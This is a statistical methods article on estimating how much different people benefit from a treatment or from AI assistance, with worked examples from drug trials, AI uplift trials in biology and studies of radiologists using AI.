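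The two models have similar c-for-benefit scores, but the regression appears to exaggerate the differences between patients, while the forest understates them. An analyst who chose by c-for-benefit would pick the regression, whose typical error is more than twice the forest's. The forest's error of 3 points is no more than chance alone would produce in groups of this size.

Following the regression's recommendations seems to save lives compared with doing the opposite, but neither model has a clear advantage over reviewing everyone's prescriptions.

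Efthimiou and colleagues used a trial that randomly assigned 1,032 people with depression who had not recovered on sertraline either to add mirtazapine or to switch to it. A logistic regression predicted which option would help each person more, with remission as a yes-or-no outcome. Its cross-validated c-for-benefit was 0.50 or 0.51, depending on how they matched patients.

The model's calibration slope was −0.52 with patients grouped by predicted benefit, 0.40 with a regression, and 1.87 with patients grouped by similar characteristics. The model had probably found almost no real differences in benefit, so each method was mostly measuring noise. Taken at face value, the slopes would instead mean that the model had the order of patients backwards, exaggerated the differences between them, or understated them, respectively. Grouping by characteristics is especially unreliable because it can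 average away most of the variation in predicted benefit and leave too narrow a range to fit a line.

A low score doesn't prove that a model is wrong, though. *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* also describes a simulated trial of 2,000 patients in which the treatment harmed 29% and the model had exactly the right form. The model's cross-validated c-for-benefit was only 0.53, the same as the random forest's in OPERAM, and its slope was 0.63. The article recommends using c-for-benefit with caution and always reporting calibration with it.

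### What a positive result looks like

*Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy* reports more encouraging results. The researchers studied 1,022 people with this kidney disease, some of whom had taken steroids. They built an X-learner on 464 patients and tested it on the other 558. The model used clinical measurements, standard biopsy scores and features that an image-analysis system extracted from the biopsies. The outcome was time without serious kidney decline over five years.

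| Check | Patients used to build the model | Validation patients |
|---|---|---|
| C-for-benefit | 0.59 (0.53 to 0.65) | 0.60 (0.53 to 0.67) |
| Rank-weighted average treatment effect | 0.39 (0.15 to 0.64) | 0.30 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| Qini coefficient | 0.30 (0.15 to 0.42) | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.31) |

Steroids had no clear benefit on average. But in the third of validation patients with the highest predicted benefit, steroids added an estimated 0.43 years without serious decline (interval 0.18 to 0.73). In the other two thirds, the estimate was almost zero. The predictions were about right for the top and middle thirds and too high for the bottom third.

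This study would be a good example of checks that add information beyond the average effect, but it was not a randomized trial. The ranking held up in the validation patients on three measures, and the checks also showed where the predicted benefits were wrong.

However, doctors had chosen who got steroids. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between treated and untreated patients, but they had little information on doses, and unrecorded differences could have produced part of the pattern. The validation was only partly external, because 155 of its 558 patients came from the European study that supplied most of the patients used to build the model. Only 49 of the validation patients had serious kidney decline.

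The study's estimate that the model would reduce steroid use by 60.7% is misleading. The figure appears to be the share of treated validation patients who would not have received steroids under the model's recommendations, 68 out of 112. But everyone in the top third, 186 people, would receive them, so total steroid use would rise by about two thirds. Subtracting the 68 leaves only 44 treated patients in the top third, so the estimated gain of 0.43 years depends on a small group.

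The original demonstration of c-for-benefit also looked positive. Van Klaveren and colleagues compared two heart models, and the better one was the SYNTAX score II, which predicts survival after stents or heart surgery. It had been built on the SYNTAX trial of 1,800 patients, which also supplied the data for the comparison. In the same paper, they compared two versions of a prediction tool in three trials of clot-busting drugs for stroke and found almost no difference, with c-for-benefit scores of 0.584 and 0.578.

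The SYNTAX score II let eight characteristics modify the effect of treatment. The four researchers who wrote the c-for-benefit paper later helped to rebuild the score. In *Redevelopment and validation of the SYNTAX score II to individualise decision making*, Takahashi, Serruys and colleagues (2020) cite simulations showing that choosing effect modifiers from the data exaggerates how much the effect of treatment differs between patients. They kept only two modifiers, which they chose from earlier evidence, and tested the new model on 3,380 patients from three other trials. C-for-benefit alone would probably not have revealed the exaggeration.

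### Which lessons apply to AI trials

Overfitting will be at least as bad in AI trials. IST-3 had about 28 times as many participants as the typical AI trial, and its researchers still couldn't tell whether the interaction model's predictions were roughly the right size or twice as spread out as they should be. The steroid study's weakness also applies to studies of AI use outside trials, where workers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't in ways that nobody recorded.

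Noise may be less of a problem if the effects are larger. Aspirin changed the risk of a bad outcome by about one percentage point, and AI access could plausibly change performance on some tasks by much more. The number of participants needed to detect a difference in uplift falls with the square of that difference, so if the difference between novices and experienced people is ten times as large, a trial needs about a hundredth as many participants.

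Numerical scores also help, and many AI trials have them. If the scores are normally distributed, recoding them as pass or fail at the median loses about 36% of the information about an average effect, so the trial would need about 57% more participants for the same precision.

The depression trial gives a rough idea of how much this helps in practice. Efthimiou and colleagues also predicted symptom scores on a scale from 0 to 27, and following a ridge regression would have improved the average score by 0.3 to 0.5 points compared with giving everyone the same treatment. Both confidence intervals reached down to zero. For remission, following the better model gave only 0.5 extra remissions per 100 patients compared with adding mirtazapine for everyone, with an interval from −3.0 to 3.9. The results for the two outcomes are only roughly comparable, because they used different models and characteristics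 for each.

Overfitting also occurred with a numerical outcome. An ordinary regression without a penalty predicted that switching drugs would change some patients' scores by up to 15 points, over half the scale. Its calibration slope was −0.10 when patients were grouped by predicted benefit.

AI trials have another advantage over trials of emergency treatment: participants can do several tasks. Suppose scores on one task have a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the variance is luck that differs from task to task. Averaging each person's scores over four tasks reduces the standard deviation to about 16 points, which improves precision as much as recruiting 60% more participants. Within-person trials improve precision further, because they also remove stable differences in skill from the comparison.

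## Trials that give each participant one condition

When it came out, the largest published trial of AI help with hands-on laboratory biology had 153 participants, few enough that chance could hide even large differences in who gained. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modeled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though none involved a dangerous virus.

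The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| Outcome | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
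| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Every interval includes zero. Cell culture came closest to a clear benefit, with a one-sided P-value of 0.059.

Far fewer people completed all three core tasks than Hong and colleagues had expected, mainly because molecular cloning and virus production were so difficult. They had planned for 18.8% of people to complete the tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were near 6%, and Hong and colleagues estimate that this left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

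Other results suggest a modest average benefit. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The pooled model also allowed for differences in general skill, and it predicted results much better than a version without them. So some participants were consistently better than others across tasks. But the model let the AI's effect on the odds vary between tasks and not between people, so it can't show who gained more.

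### Tests for who gained more

Hong and colleagues looked for effect modifiers only in cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. For each characteristic, they compared a model in which the AI multiplied everyone's odds of success by the same factor with a model in which that factor could vary with the characteristic. The ratio in the table is the number by which this factor is multiplied when the characteristic rises by one standard deviation, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

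| Characteristic | Ratio | 95% interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Prior AI experience | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |

They report accurately that these analyses identified no subgroup with a substantially different effect, but this isn't evidence that no such subgroup exists. Nonverbal reasoning has the widest interval of the three, even though its P-value, the highest, makes it look like the clearest negative result. The data are compatible with the AI's odds ratio more than doubling, or falling by more than half, with each standard deviation increase in reasoning ability.

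By the trial's estimates for each arm, AI access would have raised the cell culture success rate from about 48% to 74% among people one standard deviation below average in prior AI experience, and left it at about 63% among people one standard deviation above average. A difference that large would matter to an employer or a risk assessor if it were real, but the test for it gave a P-value of 0.12. If none of the three characteristics mattered, the smallest of three independent P-values would be that low about a third of the time.

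Nonverbal reasoning seems to have predicted success in both arms, with almost the same odds ratio without AI (1.95) as with it (1.84). The association was statistically significant only without AI (P = 0.020, compared with P = 0.075 with AI), but this difference in significance does not show that AI made reasoning ability matter less. There is no sign that reasoning ability predicted who would gain from AI.

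Some of the characteristics were not true baseline measurements. Participants filled in the "baseline" surveys at the fifth session, after the AI group had been using AI for several days, which could have affected what they said about their earlier experience. The reasoning test was at the end of the study, and only 127 of the 153 participants took it. Reasoning ability probably didn't change much in eight weeks, but the test results leave out most of the people who quit.

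Hong and colleagues also tested whether the AI's effect varied with the number of YouTube searches (P = 0.38). People made those searches after assignment, and the AI group searched the internet less overall. The number of searches is therefore partly a result of having AI, so it can't serve as an effect modifier.

The participants were also too similar in experience to test its effect well. On a 30-point scale of biology experience, 84% scored 10 or less. If scores had varied twice as widely, the standard error of the estimated effect per point would have been half as large, the same improvement as recruiting four times as many participants. Everyone also received four hours of training in AI use before assignment, which may have narrowed the differences in AI skill.

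The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that specialists may gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts in neighboring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A trial that admits only novices can't test either idea.

### What c-for-benefit could have shown

Hong and colleagues did not predict each participant's uplift, so they could not report c-for-benefit or a calibration slope. A search of preprints posted since 2025 found no AI trial that reported c-for-benefit, but it did not cover medical databases or the wider web. A rough calculation shows that c-for-benefit could have revealed little in this trial.

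Suppose an analyst takes a model built on other people's data and uses it to predict uplift for these participants, then matches them into 76 pairs. With cell culture success rates of 68.8% and 55.3%, about 23 pairs would have an observed difference of +1, 40 would have 0 and 13 would have −1. The number of comparisons between pairs with unequal differences is:

23 × 40 + 23 × 13 + 40 × 13 = 1,739

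If the predictions have nothing to do with uplift, c-for-benefit will vary around 0.5 by chance. Its standard error follows from a formula for Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree. Let S be the number of comparisons that the model orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly. With n pairs, and t pairs in each group that shares the same observed difference:

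variance of S = [n(n − 1)(2n + 5) − sum of t(t − 1)(2t + 5)] ÷ 18

For cell culture, the variance of S is (894,900 − 163,242) ÷ 18, or about 40,600, so its standard deviation is about 202. Since c-for-benefit equals ½ + S ÷ (2 × 1,739), its standard error is 202 ÷ 3,478, or about 0.058. The variance formula assumes that no two pairs have the same predicted uplift.

| Outcome | Pairs at +1, 0 and −1 | Standard error | Range of 95% of scores for a useless model |
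|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 23, 40, 13 | 0.058 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| All three core tasks | 4, 67, 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| A score with no ties | – | 0.039 | 0.42 to 0.58 |

The perfect model in the earlier example scored 0.59, which is inside the range for cell culture. A perfect model could also have gone unnoticed if the estimate for AI experience were right, because the true effects would score only about 0.58 if half the participants gained 26 points and the other half gained 1.

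The primary outcome is worse because so few people completed all three tasks. In about 67 of the 76 pairs, both members would have the same outcome, so most comparisons between pairs would be excluded.

An analyst could reduce the number of ties by using a finer outcome. The researchers recorded how far each participant got in each task, and a count of steps completed would separate many people who have the same pass-or-fail result. The last row of the table shows the limit of this approach with 76 pairs.

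To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true score of 0.55 from 0.5, an analyst needs a standard error of 0.05 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.018. With outcomes like those in cell culture, this requires about 800 pairs, or 1,600 people. A true score of 0.59 would require about 250 pairs. The analyst can't test the model on people whose data helped build it. If the analyst used half of the 153 participants to build the model, only 38 pairs would be left for testing, and a useless model could score anywhere from 0.34 to 0.66.

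If the predicted uplifts had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the calibration slope would be about 0.8, as in the earlier example with 110 participants.

A laboratory trial ten times as large seems unlikely soon. The existing trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, an AI evaluation organization whose staff helped lead it.

### Why differences in uplift need so many people

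The simplest way to test for an effect modifier is to split the participants into two groups and compare their uplifts. Suppose N people are divided equally between the arms, and their scores have standard deviation σ. Each arm has N/2 people, so the variance of its mean is 2σ²/N. Average uplift is the difference between two such means, so its variance is 4σ²/N.

Now suppose half the participants are novices and half are experienced. The uplift in each half comes from only N/2 people, which doubles its variance to 8σ²/N. The gap between the two uplifts has the sum of their variances, 16σ²/N. The standard errors are therefore:

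average uplift: 2σ ÷ √N

gap in uplift between the halves: 4σ ÷ √N

The standard error of the gap is twice that of the average uplift. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a trial needs four times as many people to detect a gap as large as the average uplift as it needs to detect the average uplift itself with the same power. If the gap is half as large, the standard error must be halved again, and the trial needs 16 times as many people.

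In the cell culture results, the margin of error is about 15 points for the average uplift and about 31 points for the gap in uplift between two halves of the sample. Even if one half had gained 27 points and the other half nothing, the gap would have been smaller than its margin of error.

With these success rates, a trial would need about 390 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average uplift of 13.6 points. It would need about 1,600 to detect a 13.6-point difference in uplift between halves of the sample, and about 6,300 to detect a 6.8-point difference. Hong and colleagues used the full range of each characteristic instead of cutting the sample in half, which discards less information, but their wide intervals show that they also had too few people to measure such differences precisely.

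Unequal groups make the gap in uplift even harder to detect. If only a fifth of the participants are experienced, the variance of the estimated gap rises from 16σ²/N to 25σ²/N. Detecting a gap as large as the average uplift then takes more than six times as many participants as detecting the average uplift.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, recommends choosing meaningful subgroups in advance, such as levels of baseline skill, and recruiting enough people to compare them. It also recommends testing whether the effect differs between subgroups, instead of testing each subgroup separately, and labeling unplanned comparisons as exploratory. If a trial is too small for subgroup analysis, researchers should say so.

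The guidelines also give the fourfold figure for interactions, but it holds only when the gap between groups is as large as the average uplift and the groups are the same size. They recommend planning for an average effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and requiring a P-value below 0.005. With 80% power, detecting the average effect takes about 330 to 590 participants. Detecting a gap of the same size would take about 1,300 to 2,400, and detecting a gap half as large would take about 5,300 to 9,500. The uplift studies in the interview survey described earlier had a median of 110 participants.

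The guidelines also recommend measuring AI literacy and domain expertise before assignment, then randomizing within groups of similar people. Hong and colleagues, whose trial predates the guidelines, stratified only by morning and afternoon sessions, to ensure enough laboratory space. Stratifying by expertise would have added little precision. If chance divides a group of 76 people into 34 with AI and 42 without, instead of evenly, the estimate of that group's uplift loses only about 1% of its precision. Measuring people before assignment is probably more useful, because the treatment then can't affect their answers.

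The guidelines call for reporting the range and variance of individual effects, which a parallel-group trial cannot measure without untestable assumptions. They also list patterns of AI use as a possible way to define subgroups, but these patterns arise after assignment, so they have the same flaw as the YouTube searches.

### Describing AI use instead of testing for uplift

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers shouldn't try to achieve statistical power in uplift studies. They think formal hypothesis tests don't make sense here because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather keep a detailed record of how people use the AI and where they go wrong. They also argue that regulators and developers don't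 currently need uplift studies to give a single yes-or-no answer.

A pilot trial tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished a standard protein-production task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if the AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet-only group had finished.

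The observations were more informative than the totals. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice often told participants to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Participants who used a later text-based model complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Records of this kind also helped explain the larger trial, showing details that a test for effect modifiers would not have revealed. Hong and colleagues found from transcripts that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but that the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for cloning. AI participants submitted their first requests for cloning materials sooner than the control group, but requested the correct materials at a similar rate.

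Still, differences between people are a reason to randomize more of them. An observer who watches five people use an AI can't tell whether the one who did best had a relevant trait or was lucky. Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves say that larger studies are better, all else being equal, and they recommend recording participants' demographics. If researchers did this consistently, others could pool data from several small studies to look for effect modifiers.

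Their rule of thumb for sample size seems too low. They suggest that the number of people given AI should be about one divided by the probability that a real attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group needs about 100 people, which they describe as enough to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But if 1% of people have a breakthrough with the AI, there is a 37% chance that nobody in a group of 100 will have one. It would take about 300 people to be 95% sure of seeing at least one.

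Developers already use small trials to inform release decisions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices wrote plans for a hypothetical biological task with help from either Reflection's model Beam or another AI model, Kimi K3. Citing the small sample and an outlier, Reflection says that it "can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". But a small sample and an outlier make the size of the uplift uncertain, so they can't support a conclusion that it is small. If the outlier was somebody who did unusually well, that person may also be the most important one for a risk assessment.

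### Novices on computer-based tasks

AI seems to help novices much more with biology tasks they can do on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. For the coding tasks, 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds each worked in one condition. The other ten, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between AI and internet-only conditions.

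AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.5-fold. The abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats that figure when it compares these results with the laboratory trial, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The estimate of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task is a ratio of success rates, so comparing it with 4.16 overstates the contrast, although the contrast with 3.5 is still large.

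Uplift varied widely between tasks. On a test of practical knowledge about working with human pathogens, the average score was 0.41 with AI and 0.10 without. On a long virology exercise, people with AI scored slightly lower, 0.53 compared with 0.58. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given all participants the key scientific paper, which left less for the AI to find.

The study can't show which people gained most. Each coding task had about 15 participants, with seven or eight in each condition. The ten people who did the other tasks answered hundreds of questions between them, which helps to measure each person's average uplift but doesn't add people. Even if the researchers knew all ten uplifts exactly, a characteristic unrelated to uplift would show a correlation stronger than 0.63, positive or negative, in one study out of 20.

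The calibration that Zhang and colleagues report is how well participants' confidence matched their accuracy. Participants in both conditions were overconfident, though those with AI were somewhat less so. Comparing confidence with accuracy doesn't test whether anyone's predicted uplift was the right size.

### Access to AI and use of AI

All these trials measure the effect of giving people access to AI, which can differ from the effect of using it, and even more from the effect of using it well. On one molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 0.25, while the AI alone scored 0.49. On another set of biology questions, the scores were 0.42 and 0.61. Many participants would have done better by submitting the AI's answer unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the AI tended to perform better.

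If everyone copied the AI's answers, they would all get the same score, and the people who would have done worst alone would gain the most. An analyst could then predict uplift from unaided skill. In practice, people decide when to trust the AI, so their gains also depend on their judgment, which is harder to measure before a trial.

Some people who get access never use it, and some controls use AI anyway. The guidelines recommend comparing everyone as assigned in the main analysis, and then estimating the effect among people who use AI only when a trial gives them access:

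effect of use = effect of access ÷ (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the control arm)

In the laboratory trial, two of the 77 people assigned to AI left without opening it, and four of the 76 controls reported occasional AI use. For cell culture, the effect of use is therefore 13.6 ÷ (0.974 − 0.053), or about 15 points, close to the 13.6-point effect of access.

But the answer depends on what counts as use. One possible definition in the guidelines is using the assigned AI for more than 80% of tasks. If only half the AI group had met that standard and no controls had, the formula would give 27 points. This would assume that lighter users gained nothing and attribute the whole benefit to the heavy users.

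The formula also can't correct for using AI badly. Participants generated anywhere from almost no text with AI to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Heavier users did not clearly do better at cell culture, and Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between the amount of use and success. That evidence is weak because the estimate is imprecise. Each additional standard deviation of use multiplied the odds of success by an estimated 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Struggling participants may also have asked the AI more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

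Participants' own opinions are a poor substitute for seeing each person's result both with and without AI. Over the study, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI came to think it helped less than they had believed. Both groups most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

METR points out that trials like this one measure a model's capability combined with people's ability to use it, so they may understate what more practiced users could achieve. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might help with troubleshooting. But the number of images a person uploaded did not predict success.

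Whether this matters depends on the decision. An employer who plans to give out licenses with a few hours of training needs the effect of access under those conditions. A risk assessor worried about a determined attacker needs to know what people could do after months of practice. To measure the effect of better use, researchers would have to randomize it, for example by giving a randomly chosen half of the AI group much more training.

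These trials can also leave participants little choice about whether and how they use AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), a large randomized field experiment, gave researchers AI feedback on their manuscripts, which separated the effect of the feedback from differences in who seeks out AI and how they use it. Researchers with fewer linguistic or professional advantages benefited more. If they are also less likely to seek out AI feedback, a trial that only offered access could find a smaller difference, or even one in the opposite direction.

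## Trials in which each participant works with and without the AI

In a within-person trial, each participant does several tasks with the AI and several without it, and the difference between their two average scores estimates their uplift. Analysts can compare a model's predictions directly with these estimates, which avoids the matching errors that affect c-for-benefit in parallel-group trials. But each estimate is noisy and describes the person's average uplift on tasks like those in the trial.

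### Separating real differences from noise

To measure how much the AI helps each participant, researchers need to give them more than one task in each condition. If someone scores 70 on a task with the AI and 50 on another without it, the AI may have helped, or the first task may have been easier. *Submitted for Your Consideration*, an article on clinical trial design, makes the same point about trials in which each patient takes each of two treatments once. Such trials can't separate individual differences in response from other variation, so researchers have to repeat the comparison within each person. In *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, for example, each patient takes four blood pressure drugs and then takes two of them again, which shows whether the same drug works better for that patient both times.

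Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, give the mathematics for trials in which patients switch repeatedly between two treatments. In an AI trial where each person does k tasks in each condition, it becomes:

variance of estimated uplifts = ψ² + 2σ²/k

Here ψ² is the variance of true uplift across people, and σ² is the variance of one person's scores across tasks within a condition. The analyst can estimate σ² from the scatter of each person's scores and then solve for ψ².

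Suppose each participant does four tasks in each condition, and a person's scores within a condition have a standard deviation of 20 points. Noise then adds 2 × 400 ÷ 4 = 200 to the variance of the estimates of each person's uplift. If those estimates have a variance of 300, the remaining 100 comes from real differences between people, so true uplift has a standard deviation of 10 points. The raw estimates have a standard deviation of about 17 points, which exaggerates how much people differ. If average uplift is 15 points and the distributions are normal, about 19% of participants would appear to do worse with the AI, although only about 7% really do.

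Analysts can correct individual estimates with empirical Bayes shrinkage, which pulls each one toward the average:

shrunken estimate = average + w × (person's estimate − average)

w = ψ² ÷ (ψ² + 2σ²/k)

The weight w is the share of the variance that comes from real differences, here 100 ÷ 300, or one third.

| Participant | Estimated uplift | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 25 |
| B | 15 | 15 |
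| C | −15 | 5 |

Participant C's raw estimate is a loss of 15 points, but the best guess is a gain of 5. Shrinking the estimates reduces their typical error from 14 points to 8. With 20 tasks in each condition, w would be 0.71 and participant A's estimate would shrink only to 36.

### What failed to predict radiologists' gains

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used shrinkage in a study of 140 radiologists and 324 patient cases. The AI was an image classifier, older than today's language models, that gave the probability of each of 15 findings on a chest X-ray, such as pneumonia or a fractured rib. Each of 107 radiologists read 30 cases with the AI and 30 different ones without it. Each of the other 33 read the same 60 cases with and without the AI, with two weeks between sessions.

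The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's stated probability and the average of five experts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unassisted errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. After shrinkage, the AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from an increase in error of 1.295 points to a reduction of 1.440. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) notes that the AI did not improve performance on average in the experiment that supplied the data. The average alone would therefore have hidden the gains and losses.

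Yu and colleagues then tried to predict who gained, using years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and experience with AI tools. They built a model on half of the 136 radiologists who had answered a survey, tested it on the other half, and swapped the halves. Radiologists with lower predicted gains improved by 0.091 points, and those with higher predicted gains improved by 0.070. None of the three characteristics predicted who gained on its own either.

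For comparison, the researchers split the radiologists by their estimated gains. The upper half improved by 0.472 points and the lower half got worse by 0.357, a gap of 0.828. They report that this gap is highly significant, but sorting people by their estimated gains guarantees a gap. The estimates varied by more than their estimated noise, which is better evidence of real differences. Otherwise, shrinkage would have pulled them all to the average.

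The failed predictions don't rule out a moderately useful model. If the results for the two predicted groups were independent, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 0.45 points, so the study could have missed a model that separated people half as well as the split by actual gains.

The AI's accuracy on a given case was more informative. The AI reduced radiologists' error by 0.679 points when its probability was within 20 points of the experts' average, but increased their error by 16.845 points when it was off by more than 80 points. This shows when the AI helps, but not which radiologists should have it.

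### Regression to the mean

Analysts who use skill without the AI to predict uplift can easily create a false relationship between the two if they calculate both from the same unaided scores. If someone has bad luck on the tasks without the AI, their unaided score will be too low and their estimated uplift too high. On average, they will do better on other tasks with or without the AI, an effect called regression to the mean.

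Suppose everyone gains exactly 15 points and does four tasks in each condition. True skill has a variance of 225, and luck adds 400 ÷ 4 = 100 to the variance of the average score without the AI. If the analyst regresses estimated uplift on that average, the slope is:

−100 ÷ (225 + 100) ≈ −0.31

People who score 10 points lower without the AI appear to gain 3 points more from it, even though everyone gains the same amount.

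When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure radiologists' unassisted error and the AI's effect, each extra point of unassisted error was associated with 0.357 points more benefit (P < 0.001). They then used split sampling, measuring the benefit on each case and the radiologist's skill on their other unassisted cases. The slope was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

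Split sampling removes the false slope, but skill scores still contain luck, which makes any real relationship look weaker. In the example, leaving out one of the four tasks would give a skill score in which 63% of the variance is real, so the estimated slope would be 63% of the true slope. Yu and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the slope by the estimated share of real variance.

Skill may still matter despite the loss of significance. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed 227 radiologists from the same dataset, including some Yu and colleagues had left out, and scored each diagnosis as right or wrong. On average, the AI raised accuracy from 90.09% to 90.61%. Less accurate radiologists seemed to gain more, but the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

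The relationship was stronger after Martin adjusted for how closely each radiologist's confidence matched their accuracy. With this adjustment, radiologists whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.685 percentage points more, and those whose confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained 0.493 points more. Both results were significant in the full sample, but neither was in a subsample of 140 meant to resemble Yu and colleagues' sample.

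The result for confidence looks fragile. It was strongest among 35 radiologists who got the AI only on their second look at a case, so the AI's effect was mixed up with the effect of a second look. Without these radiologists, the result was not significant (p = 0.13). Martin also fitted the model to all the radiologists and did not test its predictions on new ones.

### Scoring predictions against people's own results

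Concordance in a within-person trial works like c-for-benefit, but the analyst compares individual participants by their own estimated uplift instead of comparing matched pairs. With 140 participants, there are 9,730 comparisons.

Noise in the estimates pulls concordance toward 0.5, because it puts some people in the wrong order. If uplift, predictions and noise are normally distributed, the expected concordance is:

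½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π, where ρ = (correlation between predicted and true uplift) × √w

The table uses the earlier example, in which the standard deviation is 10 points for true uplift and 20 points for a person's task scores.

| Tasks in each condition | Share of variance that is real (w) | Concordance, perfect predictions | Concordance, predictions correlated 0.5 with true uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
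| 1 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.66 |

An analyst who knows w can use the formula in reverse to get the correlation between the predictions and true uplift from the concordance. With four tasks in each condition, a concordance of 0.59 implies a correlation of about 0.5. Shrinking the estimates first doesn't change the concordance if everyone did the same number of tasks, because the estimates stay in the same order.

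Chance also affects the score more when there are fewer participants. A useless model would usually score between 0.44 and 0.56 with 140 participants, but between 0.32 and 0.68 with 16.

For calibration, the analyst regresses each person's estimated uplift on their predicted uplift. Noise in the estimates makes the calibration slope less precise but doesn't bias it. The analyst should use the raw estimates, because shrinking them with a weight of one third would cut the slope to a third and make perfect predictions look three times too spread out.

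This design gives a much more precise slope than a parallel-group trial. Suppose 110 people do eight tasks each, and the predictions of their uplift are correct and have a standard deviation of 10 points. If everyone does half the tasks with the AI, the standard error of the slope is about 0.13. If each person does all eight tasks in one condition, it is about 0.32, because differences in skill between people no longer cancel out. The parallel-group trial would need 5.5 times as many people to be as precise.

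Another option is to predict people's uplift from their own earlier results. Yu and colleagues found no reliable predictors of how radiologists respond to the AI, so they suggest measuring each radiologist's response on realistic cases before deciding whether to provide it. An analyst can test this approach by estimating uplift from half of each person's tasks and comparing it with the estimate from the other half. In the example with four tasks in each condition, the two estimates would have a correlation of only 0.2 and a concordance of 0.56 even if each person's true uplift never changed, so a weak result could mean only that people did too few tasks.

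### What the design costs

Participants improve with practice and get tired, so the order of the conditions matters. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays without AI and then 50 others with it. Their average score rose from 597 to 619, and their time fell from 3,279 to 1,926 seconds. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier cases. Randomizing the order prevents bias from order on average, but a participant may still do most of their AI tasks late in the study by chance.

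Carry-over occurs when working in one condition changes later performance in the other. Araujo and colleagues recommend making each treatment period long enough for the effects of the previous treatment to disappear. That works for many drugs, but *Response heterogeneity* warns that the effects of psychological therapies may persist. AI use could have lasting effects too, if people learn from the AI or lose practice at working without it.

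*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skills, describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. But on a later task without AI, the benefit of having used it was concentrated among senior lawyers, and juniors showed no average gain. In a within-person trial, such carry-over would raise senior lawyers' scores without AI and make their uplift look too small. A model would then overestimate how much AI's effect depends on experience.

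Carry-over can also make a within-person trial overstate uplift, if using AI weakens participants' unaided performance. The same review cites a study of doctors who began using AI routinely in colonoscopies. In colonoscopies without AI, the rate at which they found adenomas (potentially precancerous growths) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the decline.

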